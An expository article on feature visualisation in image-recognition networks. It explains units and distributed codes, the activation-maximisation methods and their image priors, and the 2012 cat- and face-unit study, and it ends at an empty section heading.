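# What neuron-level feature visualisation shows about learned representations in vision networks

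## What a unit is and what it means to say that it represents something

Feature visualisation is a set of methods for finding out what part of a trained image-recognition network responds to, usually a single unit, one of the thousands of small detectors that make up the network. The methods produce two kinds of pictures for a unit: photographs from a dataset that activate it most strongly, and synthetic images that a program adjusts step by step to increase its output. Units near the start of a network tend to yield stripes and textures, while later ones tend to yield things that look like dog snouts, wheels or buildings. Researchers have used such pictures to argue that vision networks build abstractions layer by layer, that certain units stand for single things such as a face, a cat or Spider-Man, and even that machines are coming closer to general intelligence.

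Each of these arguments goes from a picture to a statement about what a network represents, but "represents" is used in different senses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, doubted in their review *Use and usability* that even they could agree on one definition. In the loosest sense they describe, which is common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about an image represents it. A layer's representation of an image is then the pattern of numbers that the image produces there. Stricter senses also require that the information be in a form that later parts of the network could use, or that those parts do use it.

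### From pixels to activations

A colour image enters a vision network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones for the next. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, give the standard formula for a single unit:

*h* = *F*(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

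The *x*'s are the unit's inputs, the *w*'s are its weights, *b* is a constant called the bias, and *F* is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of *F* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, *h*, is the unit's activation.

A unit might take the brightness of two adjacent pixels as input, with a weight of +1 on the left pixel, a weight of −1 on the right pixel, and a bias of −0.2. If the left pixel is bright (0.9) and the right one is dark (0.1), the activation is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both pixels are grey (0.5), the sum is −0.2 and the activation is zero. The unit crudely detects edges whose bright side is on the left.

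A convolutional network applies each set of weights at positions across the image, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel. The first layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, has 96 sets of weights, according to *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017). Each set is applied to a window of 11 by 11 pixels that moves four pixels at a time, which gives 55 by 55 positions. The layer therefore has 96 channels but 290,400 activations. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) were counting activations when they put AlexNet's size at 650,000 neurons in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

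For most questions about what a detector detects, its position doesn't matter. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, recommends visualising channels partly because networks often have millions of neurons, far too many to look at. For a convolutional network, "unit" therefore means a whole channel, which is one detector applied at every position. Measuring a channel's activation for an image requires choosing how to summarise it over positions, such as by taking the maximum or the average. A small dog in one corner may raise the maximum a lot but the average hardly at all.

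Many networks insert pooling between convolutional layers. Pooling replaces each small neighbourhood of activations with its average or maximum, which, as Hadji and Wildes explain, makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image. It also lets units in later layers receive input from larger parts of the image, so a late unit can respond to an entire object, while an early unit receives input from too small an area to detect anything much bigger than an edge. In a classifier, the last layer has one unit per category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit has the highest activation.

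Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network processes images whose correct labels are known, and a procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Readings*, a course outline by Weinman, describes this as fitting a function to examples by gradient descent, which means taking small steps toward improvement. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The labels specify only what the last layer should do, not whether a unit in a middle layer should detect fur or wheels, so researchers have to find out after training what that unit detects.

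Six networks, or families of networks, come up again and again in this research:

- AlexNet has five convolutional layers, three further layers in which every unit connects to all units of the layer before, and about 60 million weights. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts.
- InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network that Google researchers published in 2014. It has over 5,000 channels, and many of the best-known feature visualisations come from it.
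- ResNet-50, from Microsoft in 2015, is a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to its output, which makes great depth easier to train.
- Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. They apply the same weights to every patch, so a unit can again be one detector used across the whole image.
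- CLIP, from OpenAI in 2021, is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learned to match pictures with their captions.
- DINO, from Facebook's AI researchers in 2021, learned without labels or captions, by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

### One unit for one thing, or a pattern over many

How could a layer of units encode what is in a picture? Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, set out two options. In a local representation each thing has a unit to itself. In a distributed one each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. Suppose a layer has to tell four things apart, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one:

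| | Local code, four units | Distributed code, two units |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 |
| bus | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 |

The second unit alone is enough to identify a dog in the local code, but neither unit means "dog" in the distributed code, so one has to look at both.

The distributed code can represent far more things with the same number of units. *N* on-off units can represent *N* things in a local code and 2^*N* in a distributed code, so 20 units can represent either 20 things or 1,048,576. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) compares a local code to a computer keyboard, with one key per letter, and a distributed code to ASCII, the binary scheme in which computers store characters. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes codes between these two, in which a small share of the units is active for each item.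 If exactly two units out of 100 are active at a time, there are 4,950 possible pairs.

Distributed codes also generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the weight changes also alter what it predicts about gorillas. With a separate unit for each species, the gorilla unit's connections would stay the same. Distributed codes are harder to interpret, though. Hinton and colleagues granted that local codes are easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. Methods that inspect one unit at a time therefore work best on local codes.

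A distributed code can still have units that make sense individually. In the table, the first unit is active for animals and the second for the larger member of each pair. But the patterns could instead be 1 1 for cat, 0 1 for dog, 0 0 for car and 1 0 for bus. These patterns still distinguish the four things, but the first unit is now active for cats and buses, a combination that no ordinary word covers. (Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units.) Földiák thought that what the components of a code stand for is much more significant than how many are active at once.

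Whether a code is local also depends on what it is taken to encode. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to a defence of "grandmother cells", using a model of reading that has a layer of letter units and a layer of word units. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since "time" activates four letter units and each of those also takes part in other words. Similarly, in a vision network, a layer with one unit for wheels and another for windscreens has a local code for car parts and a distributed code for cars, so finding the wheel unit does not show how the network encodes a car.

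*Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns* (2018) points out that the training labels impose a local code on the last layer of a classifier. Whether the earlier layers also use a local code is an open question.

### Three claims about a unit

*Learned Features* shows a dog-detecting channel in an Inception network. Calling a unit a "dog detector" can mean that it responds to dogs, that it responds only to dogs, or that the network uses it to recognise dogs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require all three before linking a neuron to the concept of blue. Its activation should be large for the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and manipulating it should shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. But a unit can meet one of these conditions without meeting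 the others, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that a unit responds to dogs, researchers show it photographs of dogs and record high activations, but the photographs also contain other things. *Learned Features* notes that if the images that excite a unit most all show a dog with a tennis ball, the unit may be responding to the dog, the ball or both. Földiák raises the same worry about brain cells that seem to prefer faces, since two roughly aligned bars, like the eyebrows on most faces, might be enough to trigger them. The remedy is to test each part separately, using images that contain only the dog or only the ball.

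The claim that a unit responds only to dogs is also a claim about every image without a dog. Plaut and McClelland discuss an experiment on the temporal lobe in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces. It might have responded to other faces if the experimenters had shown any, and Plaut and McClelland conclude that nobody can prove that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. Artificial networks are easier to test, because a researcher can run a million images through one and record every unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes an AlexNet unit with its threshold set to pick out monarch butterflies as well as possible. Over 99% of the images that exceed this threshold show something else.

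Such a figure is unsurprising when monarchs are rare. Suppose that one image in a thousand shows a monarch, and that a unit exceeds its threshold for every monarch and for a tenth of all other images. Among a million images, the unit would respond to 1,000 monarchs and 99,900 others. A monarch is ten times as likely as another image to excite the unit, yet about 99% of the images that excite it do not show monarchs. The unit therefore carries information about monarchs, even though it is far from responding only to them.

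Recording activations alone cannot show whether the network uses a unit, because that is a causal question. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) makes the general point that one shows use by intervening on the internal state and checking what changes downstream. A network can contain information that it doesn't need for its task. Baker and colleagues cite a convolutional network trained only to categorise objects, whose middle layers also contain the object's pose in an easily readable form. High activation does not guarantee importance either. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) compares how active each unit is during a task with how much the network's performance relies on it. The two are correlated (0.66), but many highly active units matter little.

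The results of interventions can also be ambiguous. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, whereas permanent damage to it causes only a temporary deficit. Parts of artificial networks can likewise compensate for a removed component, so removing a unit may have little effect even if the network normally uses it. A large effect shows that the unit matters, but not what it does.

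Hu and colleagues stress that a unit can be selective without contributing causally to the network's output, and vice versa. A unit that is active for both cats and buses may be indispensable for recognising cats, while removing a unit that is active only for cats may change nothing because its outgoing weights are so close to zero.

### Two senses of abstraction

"Abstract" can also mean two things. *Learned Features* describes the features of higher layers as more abstract, meaning that they progress from edges and textures to parts and objects. An object detector is more abstract than an edge detector because its target is more complex and its response is more invariant. A cat detector, for example, responds the same way when the cat is bigger, further to the left or turned sideways. "Abstract" can also describe a response to the idea of a cat, whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing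 or the written word. Baker and colleagues group the two senses together as ways of making a representation usable. Their example is a state that encodes "there is a cat" from any angle and regardless of whether one sees, feels or hears the animal.

It seems better to treat tolerance to changes in viewpoint separately from a shared response to pictures and words, because a network would have to learn them in very different ways. Photographs of a cat from neighbouring angles resemble each other, and training a classifier to give them all the same label directly encourages it to merge them. Pooling already provides some tolerance to shifts. A photograph of a cat and the letters C-A-T look almost nothing alike, and training on labelled photographs does little to encourage a network to connect them.

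Invariance and a response to the idea also require different tests. An experimenter tests for invariance by keeping the object fixed and varying its size, angle or position. Testing for a response to the idea requires drawings, and words shown without a picture of the object. Even a unit that responds to the words may have learned only what the object looks like. Shopfronts usually have signs, so a unit could respond to the word "shop" because it learned the lettering as another visible part of a shopfront.

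## Images optimised to excite one unit

Activation maximisation reverses the roles that images and weights have in training. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image, a little at a time, so that the activation of one chosen unit rises. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and stated it as an optimisation problem:

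maximise *h*(*x*) over all images *x* with ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation, and ‖*x*‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the norm were not fixed at ρ, the problem might have no answer, since doubling every pixel value would double the output of a linear unit.

The search starts from random pixels. Backpropagation, which in training gives the effect of each weight on the error, can also give the effect of each pixel on the activation. Each step then moves every pixel in the direction that helps:

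*x* ← *x* + η ∂*h*/∂*x*

The number η sets the step size. For example, the edge unit from the previous section has an activation of 0.6 when the left pixel is 0.9 and the right pixel is 0.1. The derivative for each pixel is its weight, +1 on the left and −1 on the right, so a step with η = 0.05 changes the pixels to 0.95 and 0.05, and the activation rises to 0.7. If both pixels start grey, however, *F* outputs zero, and a small change to either pixel has no effect. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximising the sum that goes into *F*.

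For a unit in the first layer, the image that excites it most is a scaled copy of its weights. In later layers the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so the program has to recompute the gradient at every step and may stop at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore started from nine random images per unit. Their networks were small, with three layers trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns looked like rough digits, others like corners, and each pattern mostly excited its own unit more than the others. With patches 20 pixels wide, though, different starts no longer led to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the images were so simple.

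### Why the plain method gives noise

On networks for full-sized photographs, the plain method produces images that excite the unit strongly but look like static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call these images a kind of optical illusion for neural networks in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The static consists of high-frequency detail, meaning brightness that changes from one pixel to the next.

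This can happen because many tiny pixel changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.01 in the right direction adds 0.0001 to a unit's activation. Nobody would notice such a change, but all of them together add about 15. The objective measures only activation, so a dog's head scores no higher than thousands of coordinated specks that excite the unit equally. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong, seem closely related.

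Olah and colleagues think that the network's structure also contributes to the noise. If a window three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies in two windows and the rest lie in only one, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern whatever the unit detects. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

The noise does reveal something about the unit, since it really does excite it. But it reveals little about how the unit responds to photographs, which is usually what researchers want to know. They therefore steer the search towards images that resemble photographs, often by subtracting a penalty:

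maximise *h*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

The penalty *R* is large for unnatural images, and λ sets its weight. Researchers call this kind of penalty, or any other method of discouraging unnatural images, a regulariser. Each regulariser builds in an assumption, called a prior, about what images look like.

### The remedies and what they assume

**Frequency penalties** are based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are usually similar. One of them, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbours. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7, while four zeros followed by four ones have a total variation of 1. It therefore mainly penalises checkerboards, but also genuine edges. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect and drawback. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers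 because earlier images had been hard to recognise.

**Random shifts and rotations** move, turn or rescale the image slightly before each step, on the assumption that whatever the unit detects survives a small movement. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its black and white squares, so on average the pattern does not increase the unit's activation, whereas an ear remains recognisable after the same shift. Olah and colleagues use 2,560 steps, each with a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and another shift of up to 8 pixels.

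**Optimising in Fourier space** means adjusting the waves that add up to an image instead of its pixels. These waves range from broad gradations of light to ripples one pixel wide, and in photographs the broad ones are much the strongest. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that a gradient ascent step of a given size alters the broad ones most. They also corrected for the tendency of red, green and blue to rise and fall together. Every image remains possible, but the search reaches a different peak. They could not tell whether the method merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

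**MACO**, short for magnitude-constrained optimisation, turns that preference into a rule. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier method breaks down on newer networks. Its images for a vision transformer had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO fixes every magnitude at the ImageNet average and optimises only the phases:

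*x* = ℱ⁻¹(*r*e^{iφ}), with *r* fixed and φ free

The symbol ℱ⁻¹ stands for adding the waves up into an image. The justification for the method comes from experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. The phases determine where waves reinforce each other, and so where edges appear. The drawback is that every image contains the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, whether the unit detects clear sky or wire mesh.

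**Learned priors** leave the description of natural images to a second network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator *G*, a network trained to turn a list of numbers *y* into a picture that passes for an ImageNet photograph. They then searched for the best list instead of the best pixels:

maximise *h*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖

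The resulting images look almost real. The method assumes that the generator can produce whatever the unit detects, but it produced poor images of human and animal faces for units in the middle of the network.

### What excites a unit and what accompanies it

It would be simpler to collect the photographs that excite a unit most. But photographs leave open which of the things in them matters, as with the dog and the tennis ball in the previous section. An image built from noise should contain a thing only if it raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues make this point with a lawn-mower unit whose optimised image included grass. (Their own example is less clear-cut than it looks. Their generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, so it could have supplied the grass along with the mower.)

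In *Inceptionism*, the Google blog post behind DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the category "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. Photographs of weightlifters could have suggested that the unit responds to arms but not confirmed it, since the unit might respond only to the dumbbell. The prior in the post required images to share simple statistics with photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This prior contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. The images do not show how much the arm matters, though, because a dumbbell alone might excite the unit nearly as much.

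DeepDream starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a whole layer already detects, by increasing the sum of the layer's squared activations. If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, each round makes it more bird-like, which makes the layer respond more strongly. The pictures became popular as art, but they show what a layer responds to as a whole, without separating its units. Only later work applied the same techniques to individual neurons, according to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018).

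Olah and colleagues optimised an image for unit 143 of mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1. It showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once and added a "diversity term" to the objective. This term measures which channels of a layer are active together in each image and penalises pairs of images with similar measurements. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. If the unit detects this texture, it should also respond to fur-like textures on things other than dogs. The photographs that excited it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

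In this example, the single optimised image gave a misleading impression, which comparison with varied images and photographs corrected. The diversity term can also mislead, because rewarding differences between the images can add irrelevant things, such as eyes. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used a similar search, but to find out which changes a unit ignores. They looked for images that all excite the unit but differ as much as possible.

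Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed which parts of a photograph cause an activation without optimising an image. Their method, deconvolution, starts with a photograph and one activation that it produced. It sets all other activations in the layer to zero and runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value, so the method records these positions during the forward pass and uses them when running backwards. At each layer, it also removes negative values and applies the same weights in flipped form. The result is a rough image of the parts of the photograph that contributed to the activation.

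The nine image patches that most excited one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the sketches showed grass in the background of each. Zeiler and Fergus also checked some sketches by moving a grey square across the photograph. The unit's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the sketch. However, deconvolution can only explain responses to photographs already found, and the recorded positions give each sketch the layout of its photograph.

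### Several images for one unit

Some units respond to several things that do not belong in the same picture. The "grocery store" unit in a classifier's last layer has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, argued that ordinary optimisation mixes these subjects because different areas of the image develop towards different ones. They sorted about 1,300 training photographs of a category into ten clusters, according to the activations each produced in a late layer. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 most central photographs and started gradient ascent from that blurry average instead of from noise.

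This produced separate images of red, yellow and green bell peppers, singly and in groups. For each unit inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that excited it most. The resulting images for a unit hardly differed in the first two layers, but from the third layer onwards they varied increasingly, first in angle and colour and later in the kind of object. One unit in the sixth layer produced what looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that excited it most also included whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it best.

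The starting image acts as another prior, influencing the result without fully determining it. For one unit, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also starts from a natural image, to try to show what a unit responds to in that image. The number of clusters is chosen by hand, so ten pictures do not mean that a unit detects ten things.

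### From edges to objects

The best-known result of this work is a sequence of pictures from InceptionV1. Google's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the article by Olah and colleagues, describes a network that first detects edges, then uses them to detect textures, and so on to patterns and parts of objects. Koop (2021), in *Information Visualization*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the sequence with the names of the layers:

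| Stage | Layers of InceptionV1 |
|---|---|
| Edges | conv2d0 |
| Textures | mixed3a |
| Patterns | mixed4a |
| Parts | mixed4b, mixed4c |
| Objects | mixed4d, mixed4e |

The pictures show a small selection of the network's thousands of channels. Olah and colleagues published images of every channel in an appendix, so anyone can check the selection, but they did not report what share of the channels in each layer fit that layer's label. Some of their own examples fit badly. Unit 143 belongs to a "patterns" layer but detects a texture. Unit 55 of mixed4e, an "objects" layer, responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. The five labels are better read as a trend than as a description of every unit.

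The trend is credible because Zeiler and Fergus found a similar one with a different method, in a network similar to AlexNet, and they displayed a random subset of units. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards in varying positions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) averages activations over many images, which avoids having to choose units, and it also found well-formed features in InceptionV1, including buildings, food and animal ears.

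Part of the trend was inevitable, because early units receive input from too small an area to detect whole objects. The late units are more informative, because they could have responded to large areas of texture but often turned out to respond to parts and objects instead. The word "uses" in Google's description also implies that the texture units get their input from edge units in a way that explains what they do. Pictures of single units cannot establish this, because they don't show the connections between units.

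### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Stronger priors give more natural images but make it harder to tell whether the content came from the unit or the prior. Nguyen and colleagues tested this for their generator by training three new networks on 2,000 categories each, half of them ordinary and half made of altered photographs. In one network the altered photographs had been cut into quarters and rejoined in random order, in another their colour channels had been swapped, and in the third they had been blurred. Although the generator had learned only from normal photographs, its images for units trained on altered categories came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred.

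This shows that the prior did not erase what the units had learned, but the prior may have added things, such as the grass under the mower. The researchers' choices can also affect the images. Nguyen and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it excited its unit.

Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off by removing parts of MACO one after another. They used a vision transformer and recorded the activation of the category unit along with FID, a measure of distance from real photographs on which lower is better:

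| Version of MACO | Activation | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mask that hides unimportant areas | 5.05 | 208 |
| Also without random crops | 8.18 | 299 |
| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 325 |

The images that excited the unit most were the least natural. Fel and colleagues accept that a realistic image need not be a good explanation, and that an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature.

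Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match distributions of activations instead of maximising them. Their method records the distribution of each channel's activations in some earlier layers for a set of reference photographs, then adjusts an image until its own activations have the same distribution. It compares the two by sorting both lists of activations and measuring the differences between values of equal rank. An image with thirty beaks matches poorly because real photographs of birds do not produce that many high activations.

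Copying photographs again raises the problem of features that merely occur together, such as birds and the grass behind them. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. If the estimate is right, grass that does not contribute to a beak unit should drop out. For category units, the standard version omits the weighting and uses random photographs of the category as references. The resulting image shows how the network encodes typical members of the category, which may include things that the unit ignores.

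VITAL's images are easier to identify than MACO's. CLIP, which played no part in making the images, named the right category for 67% of those VITAL made for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The ResNet-50 put only 29% of its own MACO images in the intended category, even though MACO had optimised them to excite that category's unit. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features in the images mislead the network. But Fel and colleagues had found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the images MACO made for a related network, ResNetV2. The two tests used different networks and image sizes, so MACO's performance may depend heavily on the set-up. Görgün and colleagues also had 58 people judge the images, and VITAL did best.

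The most recent attempt replaces the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the distribution *p* of natural images and ask how to change it as little as possible so that the average activation reaches a chosen level. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

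*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) e^{β*s*(*x*)}

where *s*(*x*) is the activation and β grows with the chosen level. Suppose that 1% of natural images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0. With β = 1, the weight of the active images grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. Images that were unusual to begin with remain unusual among them.

Ordinary regularised optimisation, which maximises *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), finds the single most probable image under a distribution in which e^{−λ*R*(*x*)} replaces *p*. The penalty therefore acts as a crude theory of natural images, and its biases show up in the picture. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) had already discussed a probabilistic interpretation of activation maximisation. The most probable outcome can also be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time,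 the likeliest sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nearly every real sequence has around 60.

Zhou and colleagues sample images from *q* with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, pushing towards higher activation at each step. They tested the method on DINOv3, a successor to DINO. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active items from a long list. Across 100 random features, their images scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO's images at nearly the same activation.

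That comparison favours any method with a good generator. Fel and colleagues had excluded learned priors from their own benchmark because such methods are bound to score well on resemblance to photographs. The matched activations are better evidence, because they show that the more natural images excited the features about as much as the less natural ones. But a diffusion model can also add plausible surroundings that don't affect the feature's activation, and equal activation would not reveal them. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite risk, that a natural-image prior will miss unnatural patterns the network uses.

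The older methods remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualises sparse-autoencoder features using penalties on pixel magnitude and total variation, together with random transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activation of a group of neurons. A weak prior is still the better choice for finding out whether a unit responds to something people wouldn't photograph, even if the resulting image is uglier.

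## Responses to natural images and the measurement of selectivity

An optimised image shows something that excites a unit, but not how often the unit is active when that thing is absent. To find out, researchers run labelled photographs through the network and compare the unit's activations with the labels. In the most famous experiment of this kind, Google researchers found a unit for cats.

### The face, cat and body units of 2012

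Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled pictures. They took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of ten million YouTube videos. A standard face-detection program found faces in less than 3% of the small patches it checked from these frames.

Without labels, the network needed another goal. Le and colleagues built an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from its own activations. Each stage of the network minimised

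‖*W*₂*W*₁ᵀ*x* − *x*‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + *H*ⱼ(*W*₁ᵀ*x*)²)

summed over the training images. Here *x* is the input, the weights *W*₁ produce the activations, and the weights *W*₂ try to rebuild *x* from them, so the first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, *H*ⱼ adds up the squared activations of a small group of units, and ε is a small constant. This term favours activations in which only a few groups are active at once, and it encourages similar features to share a group. Neither term refers to faces or to any other category.

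The network had three stages, each with a layer that filtered the image, a layer that pooled the results, and a layer that evened out local contrast. These nine layers had a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Each position had its own weights, so the network was not convolutional, and a "unit" in this study is a single neuron with one location rather than a whole channel.

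Le and colleagues then searched the trained network for the unit that best separated faces from other things. Their test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest were random ImageNet pictures. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and counted how often an activation above the threshold coincided with a face. The best unit was right for 81.7% of the images. A rule that always answers "no" is right for 64.8%, since that is the share of images without a face. They repeated the search with test sets for human bodies and cat faces, mixed in the same proportion:

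| Best single detector | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best simple filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

According to an appendix in the longer version of the paper, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), the simple filters were 100,000 random patches from the training images, and each filter's output was its similarity to the test image.

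Choosing the best of many units on the same images used for the final score can inflate that score. The untrained network is a useful check. Its best unit beat always answering "no" by only about two points, so training accounts for most of the gain. Accuracy also depended on having faces in the training images. When Le and colleagues removed every frame in which the detection program found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

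The units were still far from reliable. Always answering "no" on the face test would produce 13,026 mistakes, and the face unit made about half as many, roughly 6,800. The cat unit made little more than a quarter fewer mistakes than always answering "no" on its own test. Faces were also much more common in the test set than in most collections of pictures. An error rate of 18.3% on both faces and other images would give the face unit's reported accuracy. At that rate, if only 3% of images showed a face, about 88% of the images that exceeded the threshold would show something else.

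To test invariance, Le and colleagues shifted and rescaled ten pictures of faces and recorded the unit's average activation. They tested rotation with ten sequences of heads turning by up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the response was robust to all three changes. Robustness to turning is the most interesting result, because a profile shares few pixels with a frontal view and nothing in the network's design groups the two views together. But ten examples are a small sample, and an average can hide faces for which the response collapsed.

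Finally, to see what excited the units most, they collected the 48 test images with the highest activations for the face unit and also optimised an image by gradient steps, fixing only its norm. The image optimised for the face unit showed a human face, and the one for the cat unit showed a cat's face. This optimisation is close to the plain method that produces static in classifiers. A network that learns to rebuild pictures may be less prone to static than one that learns only to tell categories apart, though the experiment didn't test this.

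### What the search did not find

Le and colleagues found the three units because they looked for them. They had noticed that body parts and pets were the most common objects in the videos, and built test sets accordingly. In a radio interview transcribed in Public Radio East's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012), Andrew Ng, who led the project, said that cats were just one thing they happened to look for. He also said they were looking for a unit that responds strongly only to cats, which is a much higher standard than 75% accuracy.

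People who discuss the study sometimes add that the network had no unit for cars. That remark seems to go back to an interview with Ng four years later, in Fortune's *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016), an article by Roger Parloff. Ng said they had not found a neuron that responded strongly to cars, and that there were many others to which "we couldn't assign an English word". The 2012 paper reports no test for cars, so it's unclear how thorough that search was. (Cars would have been a natural thing to look for. In announcing the study, Google had used the task of telling cars from motorcycles to explain why labelling pictures is so laborious.)

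Although the network had no car unit, it could still have encoded information about cars as a pattern over many units. Some indirect evidence suggests that it had learned about more than three categories. Le and colleagues trained it further, with labels, to sort ImageNet pictures into about 20,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the same network without the unlabelled stage. But the further training changed all the weights, so this result doesn't show what the original units encoded.

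Ng's remark is important mainly because it gives a total against which to compare the number of selective units. The paper shows that at least three units in a very large network correlate with familiar categories, but it does not estimate what share of the units do. To estimate that share, researchers would have to examine every unit in a layer, including those that match no category they had thought of.

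### From human labels to Network Dissection

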